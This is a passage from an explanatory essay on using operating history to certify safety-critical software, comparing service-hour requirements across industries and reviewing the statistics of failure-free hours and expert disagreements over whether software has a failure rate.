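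The next section nevertheless lists actual error rates in the product's service history among the matters to consider. Spriggs (2013), of the British air traffic service NATS, asked whether this was just the same measure under another name. The two may differ, because a rate of defects found during testing depends on how hard the testers looked, and anyone using it has to infer what will happen in flight. An error rate in service comes from aircraft already flying, although it too depends on whether anyone notices and reports the errors.

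RTCA sets no minimum number of hours. An applicant who wants credit for service history explains to the certification authority why the history is relevant and sufficient, given how critical the software is. The authority may then accept it in place of some of the usual evidence. No single figure would be right for both cabin displays and flight controls, but without one an applicant cannot know in advance how much history will be enough.

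### Nuclear power

Between 2008 and 2010, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a case in which an American company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors, on the grounds that it had operated for four or five decades without a failure. Andy Loebl of Oak Ridge National Laboratory described the case in a reply to Ladkin on the mailing list. Loebl had to review the literature for grounds to accept or reject the argument. He did not tell the list how the review ended.

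A record that long would have started around the 1960s, so the software had almost certainly moved to new computers and changed in the process. The claim of no failures also depends on what the company counted as a failure. Loebl's notes, compiled from other people's work, include the warning that software can perform exactly as specified and still contribute to an accident. If the company recorded only departures from the specification, its log could be empty even though the software had done something dangerous.

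NRC does not license digital systems on the basis of failure statistics. In a foreword to a research report, it describes its process as relying on deterministic engineering criteria, which means a design has to meet fixed requirements whatever its estimated probability of failure. NRC's *RIL-1101* notes that digital technology changes too quickly to accumulate the service history that analog and mechanical systems have. A plant might use the same type of relay for forty years, but no manufacturer will supply the same processor for that long.

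Service history can still support the case for a development method. The Electric Power Research Institute studied control platforms whose software had systematic capability 3. It found no evidence of a software common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several channels together, in more than 1.6 billion hours of operation. NEI, which represents the American nuclear industry, relies on this research to conclude that following IEC 61508 gives reasonable assurance against such failures. The industry has decided to apply the standard's guidance to its most safety-significant systems.

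This is some of the best evidence against Ladkin's objection that nobody has shown that the prescribed methods produce better software. It would be stronger with a comparison group, because platforms developed in other ways might have done equally well. NEI extends the conclusion from the platforms to the application programs that run on them. That is a larger inference, because an application program written for one reactor did not run during any of the 1.6 billion hours.

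British practice has been more open to statistics. Ladkin told the mailing list that assessors had successfully used statistical arguments based on successful operation for emergency systems at certain English nuclear plants. He also said such arguments had been universally accepted for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the American approach.

### Why the amounts differ

| Industry and rules | Who usually holds the data | Amount asked | What the credit buys |
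|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants: IEC 61511, with NAMUR's NE 130 | Plant owner | For field devices under NE 130, 10,000 hours in ten applications or 100,000 hours in one | Use without proof of IEC 61508 development; ordinary controllers also need added protection |
| Railway signalling: EN 50129, 2003 edition | Supplier, with reports from railways | 1 million hours and at least two years for SIL 3 and SIL 4 | Added confidence, alongside a safety analysis and change records |
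| Road vehicles: ISO 26262 Part 8, 2018 edition | Carmaker or parts supplier | 12 million failure-free hours for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, at 70% confidence | An alternative path to compliance |
| Aviation: DO-178C | Applicant for certification | No fixed amount | Some certification credit, if the authority agrees |
| Nuclear power: US practice | Vendors and plant operators | No fixed amount | Supporting evidence only |

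Relative to the failure rate each industry allows, the automotive figure is a much harder test than the railway figure, even at 70% confidence. A signalling system that fails dangerously ten times as often as SIL 4 permits, or once in 10 million hours on average, still has about a 90% chance of completing 1 million hours without a dangerous failure, so it would usually pass the railway test. A car component that fails ten times as often as a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour has about six chances in a million of completing 12 million hours without failing.

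The railway figure can be lenient because the argument also rests on evidence other than service history. ISO lets history replace evidence about development, so it has to require more hours. NAMUR's figures are an exception, since they are low even though history can replace design evidence. This is probably because most problems with field devices come from deposits, corrosion or vibration, which tend to show up within months. A rare software fault could easily stay hidden for 100,000 hours, which is a good reason to keep controllers out of NE 130.

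Fleet size also affects how much operating experience an industry can reasonably require. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate 12 million hours in twelve days. Schäbe and Braband consider the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, when only 11 were in use. They estimate about 50,000 treatments before the first accident and count each one as an hour, for a total of one sixth of the 300,000 hours that IEC 61508 would require for SIL 1. A manufacturer with so few machines could not have made a statistical case, however good its records. Nuclear plants have a similar problem with software written for a single site.

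A large fleet does not guarantee good reports. Analog Devices notes that users tolerate software glitches, that minor failures often go unreported, and that redundancy elsewhere in a system can hide a failure altogether. Nuclear operators must report significant events to the regulator, but *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) still finds limited operating experience with digital systems and inconsistent classification of failure modes.

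Process plants may have the most trouble with service history, because each owner keeps separate records. Bennerscheid and Kleinert interviewed users and found that companies had not made clear who was responsible for prior-use evidence. Some followed NE 130, others used a standard equipment list or personal judgement, and some knew nothing about the subject. The data were scattered across maintenance systems, engineering databases and spreadsheets, often without the software versions needed to tell one device series from another. Bennerscheid and Kleinert also cite a German government commission's review of plant inspections, which linked more than 12% of 2,783 significant defects in chemical plants to inadequate documentation.

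NAMUR has tried to improve matters with a common method for collecting reliability data, updated in *NE 093 has been revised* (2016), and a web tool for reporting malfunctions in safety systems. Someone has to verify each entry before final acceptance, and companies can use the results to support prior-use claims. An owner with a few pressure transmitters could use the results for the transmitters, but not for the controller.

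## How many failure-free hours are needed, and under what conditions

Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 briefly derives its figures, whereas most figures in other industries' rules come without a derivation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading, and set out what an engineer has to check before using its figures.

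They think operating history can be evidence about software, but only if the software's failures satisfy the assumptions of the mathematics. Littlewood told the system-safety mailing list that there was "no advocacy here", and he accepted ("so be it") that owners can't use the results for systems that don't meet the conditions. Tudor (2015) reproduces his message in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*.

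### From right and wrong answers to a formula

Ladkin and Littlewood divide a program's possible inputs into those it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. This division is fixed, so failures are random only because the inputs arrive at random. The inputs include any abnormal readings that a broken sensor might send.

The traditional model of software failure is an urn of black and white balls, in which a black ball stands for an input that the program gets wrong. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. Statisticians call a series of such draws, with the same odds each time, a Bernoulli process. Engineers have used the urn model for software for over forty years, according to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2017).

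If a program fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.01, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An engineer who has seen 300 successes and no failures can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.01. The 95% describes the method, which would wrongly pass at most one in twenty programs that fail once in a hundred demands or more often.

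For a program that runs continuously, the urn model has to be restated in hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, derives this form for a program that repeats the same cycle many times a second. If the program handles K inputs an hour and gets each one wrong with probability p, the chance of no failure in T hours is (1 − p)ᴷᵀ. When p is tiny, this is very close to e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. The failures then form a Poisson process, the continuous-time equivalent of the urn.

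To claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ, the engineer needs a record long enough that software failing at that rate would have had only a 1 − C chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C gives:

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit, the failure-free record must last 3.0 times the average interval between failures that the limit allows, or 4.6 times for 99% confidence.

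### The hours for each level

| Level | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Functions with a PFH limit need failure-free hours, and functions with a PFD limit need successful demands. With 79,000 hours, the plant owner can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is nearly four times the SIL 1 ceiling. The owner can claim a rate below the ceiling itself with only 55% confidence. The valve's required PFD is 1 in 150, so the owner needs about 450 successful demands for 95% confidence. Two successes show only that the PFD is below 0.78.

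Even these figures are too lenient, because the limit applies to the whole safety function and, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, the software is only part of it. If the sensor, the electronics and the valve account for nine tenths of the permitted PFD, the software has one tenth left and needs ten times as many successful demands.

The figures in the first edition's Annex D are ten times as high as those above. For SIL 1 at 95% confidence, for example, it gives 3 million hours. Each level covers a band of failure rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour for SIL 1, and the figures differ because IEC calculated from the strict end of the band, while Ladkin and Littlewood used the lenient end. An engineer who quotes "the Annex D figure" should say which end it comes from.

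A manufacturer with 100 controllers running all year accumulates 876,000 hours annually. With no failures, the fleet would have enough hours at 95% confidence for SIL 1 in about four months, SIL 2 in 3.4 years, SIL 3 in 34 years and SIL 4 in 342 years. Few manufacturers will leave a program unchanged for 34 years, so SIL 2 is about the highest level a fleet of this size can support. With 10,000 controllers, SIL 3 takes four months and SIL 4 takes 3.4 years. IEC allows hours from different sites to be added together, but only for the identical software version and under requirements for use and reporting much like those of Route 2S.

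Software whose true failure rate is below the ceiling can easily fail this test. At half the ceiling, it has only a 22% chance of running for the required period without a failure. For a 90% chance, its rate has to be about 28 times lower than the ceiling.

A claim can still be made after one failure, but it needs more operating hours. The period must be long enough that software at the ceiling would have had only a 5% chance of failing at most once, which raises the factor from 3.0 to 4.74. The 100 controllers would then need 5.4 years for SIL 2 instead of 3.4. For a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the table in *MIL-STD-690D*, an American military standard, lists 299,375 hours with no failures, 474,375 with one and 629,375 with two. The manufacturer can't discard the hours before the failure and start counting again, because even poor software will eventually complete a failure-free run if it gets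 enough attempts.

### Independent runs at constant odds

The formula multiplies probabilities, so the outcome of one run must not affect the odds of the next. Suppose a pressure surge returns five times within a minute. The controller receives five nearly identical inputs, and if it handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too. The five successes therefore count as little more evidence than one. In an example in Annex D, IEC considers a program that has completed at least 7.5 million runs at several installations. It estimates that only one run in a hundred meets the conditions, so it counts 75,000 runs.

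The odds of failure must also stay the same over time. If the average time to failure is 1,000 hours at the start, the average time remaining must still be 1,000 hours after the program has run for a week. Statisticians call this property memorylessness. A program that gradually uses up its available memory lacks this property, because each hour of running brings a crash closer. Butler and Finelli point out that if the odds vary, testers have to estimate them separately for each point in a mission, which takes even more testing.

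The fleet calculation depends on this condition because it treats 100 controllers running for one year as equivalent to one controller running for 100 years. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that a million copies handling one demand each and one copy handling a million demands are the same process, or very nearly the same.

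He is right about demands that each start afresh, but the objection is stronger for software that runs continuously. If all 100 controllers restart every summer, none will reach the counter overflow at 497 days, however many hours the fleet accumulates.

### A known starting state

Ladkin defines a trial by its starting state, the input that triggers it and the output. His example is a program with a one-byte counter that goes up by three or four during each computation. If the counter starts at zero, it does not overflow. If earlier runs have left it at 255, the next increase makes it overflow, and the program might then fail every time. The chance of failure depends on what happened before, so the urn model does not apply. Resetting the counter before each run removes this dependence.

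Emergency shutdown systems for nuclear reactors often work in this way. In Ladkin's simplified version, the device monitors a signal line and triggers a shutdown if the signal stays high for a specified time. It then clears all its memory before becoming active again, so each demand is an independent trial.

Most real programs store something, but Ladkin and Littlewood show that this does not always disqualify them. For example, a program that protects against a rapid temperature rise has to remember earlier readings. It can be split into one part that calculates the rate of rise and another that acts if the rate is too high. The second part needs no memory, so its successes and failures can form a Bernoulli process. If a program resets itself at intervals, an engineer can treat all the input between two resets as one long input.

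The applicant has to prove that the software always starts in the defined state, or identify every run that didn't and leave it out of the statistics. The plant owner might manage this for the valve function, if the controller clears its memory after each trip. It would be much harder for the temperature regulation, which runs for months without a reset.

### A complete record of failures and inputs

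Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection. Someone must have noticed and recorded every failure, without false alarms, even when another failure concealed it. If a valve jams, for instance, the maintenance crew may never find out that the software had also sent it the wrong command.

Failures count even when they cause no harm. For example, if a faulty sensor reports a brief spike in a reactor's temperature and the software does not respond, the software has failed a demand, even though nothing dangerous happened. An operator would have little reason to notice or record the failure.

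If users report only half of all failures, the manufacturer needs twice as many hours, and if they report one in ten, the 300,000 hours for SIL 1 become 3 million. Usually nobody knows what proportion is reported. Ladkin (2016), in a talk also titled *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, accepts that precise enough records mostly do not exist. Aerospace engineers give this as one reason to avoid statistics, along with the impractically precise assumptions and the ease of misuse, and he agrees with all three reasons.

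The record must also cover every input that affects the software, including those its developers don't know about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of good service with a clear signal would not have revealed the dependence.

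### One hundred million hours of an operating system

Suppose a client wants to run a continuous SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system and has detailed logs of about 10⁸ hours in which that function never failed. That is more than twice the number of hours the table requires, even at 99% confidence. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calls this a common request and explains why the logs are not enough to show that the function meets SIL 3.

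Ladkin first challenges the assumption that the chance of failure is constant. Once an operating system enters a chain of internal errors that is bound to end in a crash within a few microseconds, its chance of failing in that time is 100%. Over the same length of time just after start-up, the chance is close to zero, since a system that failed so early would be unusable. He concedes that engineers could probably get around this simple counterexample, but says there are deeper difficulties.

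A more promising approach is to treat everything from start-up to shutdown as a single run, so the client has to count runs instead of hours. If a run lasts a month on average, 10⁸ hours amount to only about 137,000 runs. The input to each run is the entire sequence of events, including their relative timing, and it is very unlikely that any such sequence has ever occurred twice. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the numbers would be valid only if exactly the same sequences occurred again in future use, and they can't see how anyone could show that.

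This is stricter than the statistics require. The past and future sequences only have to come from the same distribution. If an urn holds billions of balls, each with its own number, a sample of 300 still indicates what proportion are black, even though the same 300 balls will probably never come up again. The conclusion still holds, but because the client can hardly show even that the distributions are the same. The logs cover a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a new application may use the operating system quite differently.

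The starting state is also a problem, because a correctly working system may start each run with data left over from the last one. Bernd Sieker, a colleague of Ladkin's, observed that the Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator. According to one story, a programmer added code to set this memory to zero, and the generator and some important kernel functions stopped working effectively.

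IEC nevertheless describes the statistical approach in Annex D as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems. Ladkin calls that sentence woefully misleading. His example of what the method can handle is an emergency reactor shutdown that must work 999 times in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 demands without a failure. A reactor has less than one real demand a year, so nearly all of the 3,000 have to come from tests.

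### A model that allows for memory

Schäbe and Braband think urn models make the requirements needlessly restrictive. In their model, a program can store any amount of information, and its output can depend on every input since it started. Each complete input history leads to either a correct or an incorrect output, and only a small minority lead to an incorrect one.

Schäbe and Braband then count the failures from each fault separately. The intervals between failures from one fault can follow any pattern, as long as each interval is independent of the others. By a theorem that the mathematician Bronius Grigelionis published in 1963, the sum of many such counts approaches a Poisson process if the failures from each fault are rare and independent of those from other faults. The formula for failure-free hours then applies. They compare this to the central limit theorem, under which the sum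 of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve whatever the individual quantities look like.

Littlewood had reached a similar result. In 1975 he wrote that it amounted to giving the reliability engineer "carte blanche" to assume a Poisson distribution in such situations.

In practice, the theorem requires four things:

- Outside influences trigger the faults at random.
- Each fault causes failures only rarely, and independently of the other faults.
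- The rate at which faults are triggered stays steady over time.
- After a failure, the operator restarts the system and it carries on.

The Therac-25 radiation machine shows how stored information can make failures look random to an outsider, even when nothing inside the program happens by chance. One of its faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. The other arose because the software added one to a stored value instead of setting it to a fixed number. When the value occasionally overflowed to zero, the software skipped its safety checks.

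The leftover memory in Linux would also be less of a problem for Schäbe and Braband's argument, since they treat internal sources of randomness like random influences from outside. Their theorem is less helpful when a program has only one or two faults left, because there are then few counts to add together. A fault triggered by a rare coincidence will still cause failures at roughly random times, but a counter that overflows after exactly 497 days of running will not, so engineers have to look for such faults separately.

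The two papers give the same number of hours but differ on how much an engineer must prove before using the formula. The general model is probably more realistic for a controller that stores a lot of information, but it doesn't make the records any easier to collect.

### Where the hours run out

Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. They would need even longer to estimate the rate satisfactorily, because that takes more than one failure.

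Testing can still take impractically long if testers fix each fault they find and extrapolate from how quickly the software improves. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend for a system that handles ten inputs a second. They estimated that reaching the target would take 23 fixes, and that finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

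Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output, but the versions may not fail independently because programmers can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. If each of the three versions failed once in a million inputs, independently of the others, and the system handled one input a second, the chance of two failing together within an hour would be about 10⁻⁸. But testing for independence at the required level would take as long as testing the whole system.

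Functions that rarely have to act can be tested in less time, because testers can simulate demands much faster than they occur. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing instead of 1.14 million years. They warn that slow systems usually take longer per test, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

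The plant owner's best option may be to test the controller on a rig. Simulating one pressure rise a minute would deliver 450 demands in under eight hours. The owner would have to reset the controller between demands and choose a mix of pressure rises that matches what the new vessel will produce. A few days of careful testing could then provide far more evidence about the valve function than nine years of service.

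In the other paper from that year, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculate how long software is likely to keep working after T hours without a failure. They assume there is no other evidence, so every failure rate is equally plausible at the start. Each failure-free hour makes high rates less plausible. Averaged over all failure rates, weighted by how plausible each is after T hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is T / (T + t).

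When t equals T, the chance is one half, so software that has run for nine years without a failure has an even chance of running another nine without one, and about a 90% chance of running one more. The same starting assumption also yields the earlier table, so 300,000 failure-free hours give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the SIL 1 ceiling, but only an even chance of another 300,000 hours without a failure. Both can be true because even a rate somewhat below that ceiling makes a failure quite likely over that many hours.

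Other evidence can improve the odds, but it has to be strong. Suppose an engineer wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours and has time for only 1,000 hours of testing. If earlier evidence counts as additional failure-free hours in the formula, it has to be worth 999,000 of them. The testing then adds almost nothing to what the engineer already believed. (Evidence that the program contains no relevant fault at all works differently, and can help much more.)

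Littlewood inferred from Boeing's annual safety statistics that critical computers on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a rate of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour over hundreds of millions of hours in service. He thinks new aircraft ought to be shown to be even safer before certification, but that this probably can't be done. In the message Tudor reproduces, Littlewood suggests it may be best not to fly on a new type until it has had a few million failure-free hours. At 95% confidence, 3 million such hours would support a rate of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a hundred times the A320's.

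## The objection that failure rates do not apply to software

Some engineers reject the calculation of failure-free hours altogether. They object to the idea of a software failure rate, as well as to the difficulty of measuring one.

### Software either works or it doesn't

Daniels and Tudor argue that statistics work for mechanical parts because engineers know how those parts fail and how likely each kind of failure is. Software has no comparable mechanisms, since nothing in a program corrodes, cracks or wears thin. When a mechanical engineer asks them how reliable a program is, they answer one or zero, which "does not tend to satisfy".

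Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist at MIT, doubts that software can fail at all. In the mailing-list discussion of proven in use, Leveson (2013) describes a program as a design without physical form, like a blueprint. A design may not meet its requirements, but she says it certainly does not fail "randomly".

Matthew Squair makes this objection in *RE: Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), where he imagines a program with a fatal fault that its environment never triggers. The program could run for a year or a thousand years without anyone seeing a problem. He concludes that, as long as the environment stays the same, one hour of operation is as good as a thousand, and asks why he couldn't call the program proven in use after an hour.

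### Where the randomness comes from

The same day, Ladkin (2013) replied that random inputs lead to random failures, even in a program that always treats a given input the same way.

Suppose a program has a fault that some input triggers once every 1,000 hours on average. The program has a 99.9% chance of running for one hour without a failure, a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours and a 5% chance of running for 3,000. Running for 3,000 hours without a failure is therefore fairly strong evidence against such a fault, but one hour is almost no evidence. Ladkin accepts that Squair could call a program proven in use after an hour, but only with a confidence close to zero.

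In Squair's own example, the fault never triggers, so the true failure rate in that environment is zero and a low estimate is correct, even though the program contains a fault. Squair was asking whether the program was free of faults, but a failure rate only describes how often it fails in a particular use. The next day Squair agreed that random inputs can produce random failures, and called his earlier wording a poor choice of phrase. He had meant that if the new environment differs from the old one in unknown ways, a thousand hours in the old one are no better evidence than one hour.

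Littlewood and Tudor also moved closer to agreement in March 2015. Tudor first insisted that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't", and that a messy world does not make its execution random. Later that day Tudor accepted that the environment is almost certainly random, but still denied that software has a reliability of its own. Littlewood suggested attributing reliability to a "(software, environment) pair". The term is clumsy but accurate, and it explains why IEC asks whether the old and new conditions of use match.

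Tudor and Littlewood still disagreed about what the standard should contain. Tudor wanted the IEC to remove the subject, or at least add a disclaimer that not everyone considers the approach viable. He thought that poorly informed users, including people in government, accept the text uncritically, and that industry and taxpayers bear the cost. Littlewood replied that Tudor had offered no serious analysis of that cost.

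### Inputs that do not arrive at random

The reply to this objection is weaker where inputs follow a pattern. Leveson cites NASA data from real aircraft in which software errors came in bursts, apparently when an aircraft flew close to a boundary value in the program. She also describes a study in which Ravi Iyer found that errors in a widely used operating system tended to precede hardware failures. The hardware was behaving erratically before it stopped, which overwhelmed the error-handling routines.

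A failure rate is still meaningful when failures come in bursts, because an engineer can count each approach to the boundary as one trial, as with the repeated pressure surge. But an aircraft can fly for thousands of hours without coming near the boundary, so a long record may contain few such trials.

Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and will fail the next day. They say an observer would have been highly confident that the program was correct. Ladkin replies that no statistical model justifies such confidence, and the calculation supports him. At 95% confidence, 35,040 hours without a failure show only that the program fails less often than about once in 16 months, so a failure after four years would not be surprising.

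The example is much more troubling for a fleet, because a thousand copies would accumulate 35 million hours over the same four years, enough for SIL 3 at 95% confidence, and then all fail on the same day. Ladkin answers that the date is an input, so every future date lies outside the recorded experience. The usual remedy is to separate the part of the program that depends on the date and check it by analysis. This is a good remedy if the developers know that the program uses the date, but Ladkin warns that library functions can introduce such dependencies unnoticed.

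An attacker can also choose the inputs. Daniels and Tudor mention hidden code that someone plants in a program to run under chosen conditions, perhaps years later. Ladkin concedes that triggers are hard to model if they do not occur at random. Jensen (2015), who has worked on military systems for decades, told the mailing list that few if any of the uncertainties of combat can realistically be treated as random. An enemy looks for inputs that make the software fail, so the past frequency of those inputs is a poor guide to their future frequency. This is less of a concern when the input is the pressure in a vessel, although someone still has to protect the controller from intruders.

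### Hours or demands

After accepting that the inputs matter, Squair called hours run "essentially a side issue". The amount of operation needed depends on how varied the inputs are, how often they arrive and how much confidence the engineer wants. An hour may be enough if the inputs hardly vary, but any number of hours may be too few if they are very complex. Ladkin similarly notes that three hours of operation might contain no trials, one trial or 500.

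Suppose a manufacturer has had 50 protection units in service for ten years, each with two demands a year, and none has failed. The units have run for 4.38 million hours but have had only 1,000 demands. Dividing 3.0 by 1,000 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.003 on the PFD. This is below the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 but three times the SIL 3 limit, so the record supports SIL 2 but not SIL 3. SIL 3 would take 3,000 demands in total, which means another twenty years of service. By the stricter figures in IEC's Annex D, which Daniels and Tudor reprint, even SIL 2 takes 3,000 demands, and the record supports only SIL 1.

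The hours alone would show a failure rate below 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which also falls in the SIL 2 band. But the two methods agree only because of how often the demands came:

| Demands on each unit | Running hours | Total demands | PFD below, at 95% confidence | Highest SIL the demands support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a year | 4.38 million | 1,000 | 0.003 | SIL 2 |
| One in five years | 4.38 million | 100 | 0.03 | SIL 1 |
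| One in fifty years | 4.38 million | 10 | 0.26 | None |

In the last case, a manufacturer who counted hours could still advertise a SIL 2 failure rate for units that had acted only ten times in total. That rate would be correct for plants that almost never need protection, but far too low for plants that need it more often. Even the units with a record of 1,000 demands could fail up to 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour at a site with two demands a month, which is twelve times the rate calculated from their hours.

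Hours are still the right measure for needless trips, because a unit can shut the plant down by mistake at any moment. King (2013), an engineer at Rolls-Royce, suspects that service records often contain more evidence about needless trips than about dangerous failures. He adds that functions that run continuously have a similar problem, because they spend most of their time in normal conditions, far from those where safety is at stake.

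Leveson points out that even a count of program runs can mislead, because some error-handling code may never run. The plant owner therefore needs a separate count for each function, mostly from tests if the function rarely runs. Researchers presented a demonstration of such testing to NRC, for a control system at a test reactor in Idaho. They took their test inputs from accident scenarios in a risk assessment and used the results to estimate the system's PFD.

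Squair also asked whether 300 hours in one environment are equivalent to 100 hours in each of three. Ladkin answered that the three sets of hours come from different distributions, and that adding them makes sense only if the next use will have the same mixture of environments. Squair thought that varied use was more likely to expose faults. He is probably right, but Ladkin's answer is correct for estimating a failure rate at a particular site.

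### A model without data

Derek Jones, who collects public data on software engineering, raised a different objection when Ladkin and Littlewood circulated their guide to the statistics in March 2015. He did not see how their model was useful (Jones, 2015). He wrote that he could have proposed any combination of distributions, added that it works only for data with the right properties, and been just as correct. He thought engineers should first find out what distribution their data has. The next day he asked whether anybody had empirical data to discuss.

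Ladkin replied that the urn model is a description whose conclusions are true of any software that fits it. Someone dividing apples among five children does not need field data to trust the arithmetic. When Jones pressed him, Ladkin added that data are useless without a valid method of analysis. Jones answered that theory with little or no data to support it should count as speculation.

Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but whether a particular controller fits the description is a factual question. Jones's own proposal has a practical difficulty, because software good enough for a protection system may have no recorded failures, leaving an engineer with no failure times to fit a distribution to.

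Good data on how predictions compare with later service are scarce. Leveson says that reliability models still perform poorly after 40 years of work by very bright people, and suspects that their assumptions are false. Ladkin blames the limited use of statistics on the work involved and on missing data. In the Shape of Code blog post *Good enough reliability models* (2024), Jones finds too little data to say whether any model consistently predicts better than the others. A 1987 textbook discussed 18 models and a 2021 paper discussed 16, but nearly all the data behind them come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. Jones also complains that people who calculate failure rates for safety-related software publish neither their methods nor their data.

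Many of those models predict the next failure from faults that testers have already found, so their poor record neither directly counts against the failure-free formula nor supports it. When Mahony (2020) asked whether reliability estimates can predict behaviour at all, Ladkin (2020) answered from everyday experience that if an application crashes once a day and restarts without trouble, nobody expects it to crash a thousand times today under the same use. That is convincing for frequent failures, but no user has comparable experience of a failure that occurs once in a thousand years.

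Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, calculate a worst case instead of fitting a distribution. If a program starts with N faults and developers fix each one when it causes a failure, the expected failure rate after t hours of use is at most N / (et), where e is about 2.718. A fault that triggers often will probably have caused a failure and been fixed by then, and one that triggers very rarely adds little to the rate. The faults that add most to the expected rate are those that trigger about once in t hours.

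If one fault was present at the start of the plant owner's 79,000 hours, the expected failure rate would be at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is below the SIL 1 ceiling. With three faults, the bound would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is above it. The owner would therefore need a credible estimate of the number of faults, which is hard to get from the thin development records. The result is also an average, without the 95% confidence that the failure-free formula provides.

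### Formal methods as an alternative

Daniels and Tudor conclude that the usual models make people too confident in service history. They allow one exception, a simple software interlock that stores nothing between uses. Ladkin's example, a reactor shutdown device, is similar, so both sides agree that the calculation works for at least one kind of system.

For other software, Daniels and Tudor recommend using formal methods wherever practicable, adding confidence through testing or simulation, and putting more effort into getting the requirements right. They rely heavily on aviation's record. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service by 2021, and in nearly 30 years no aircraft loss in passenger service had been attributed to software that was developed to DO-178B or its successor and failed to implement its requirements correctly.

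This record is impressive, but citing it is also an argument from operating experience, applied to a development method instead of a program. The record leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software correctly followed requirements that made it push the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor discuss these crashes and call requirements the weak link. Requirements that formal methods have shown to be consistent can still be dangerous.

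They also report a 2018 trial on six automotive functions in which the organizers planted 48 errors. Human reviewers, a commercial verification tool and a formal-methods tool all found the 48, and the formal tool found one more and was 60–80% faster. Tudor's company makes the formal tool. Because every method found all the planted errors, the trial is better evidence of speed than of safer software.

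Aviation may also reject reliability models more because its targets are extreme than because it believes software has no failure rate. Holloway quotes the 1992 edition of the guidance, which said the available methods did not give enough confidence "to the level required for this purpose". It still allowed applicants to propose a model if they could justify it, but the next edition dropped that sentence. Littlewood reads the 1992 wording as a possible admission that engineers could measure the failure rate, but not to anywhere near the level aviation needs.

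Formal methods are most useful for writing new software from a clear specification, but the plant owner has old software and hardly any specification to check it against. Ladkin describes a colleague, Michael, who has much the same problem because his company's sensors have had no software-related failures in decades but run software older than IEC 61508. Ladkin argues that avoiding statistics does nothing to help Michael decide whether to keep the software.

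## Whether a changed operating context voids the history

Under Route 2S, the plant owner has to show that the new conditions of use are the same as the old ones, or "sufficiently close" to them. Ladkin and Littlewood think the calculation of failure-free hours holds only if the operational profile at the new vessel matches the recorded one: "Not merely similar; but identical." Ladkin also uses the phrase "statistically identical", which means that each input must turn up as often in future as in the past. The old plant and the new vessel are bound to differ in some way, so the choice between these tests could decide whether the nine years count.

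### Half a million hours and a harsher plant

Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, imagines a supplier of rugged temperature sensors. Over the past year the supplier has installed 100 sensors with version 1.4 of its software. It has data from all of them, totalling just over half a million hours without a dangerous failure.

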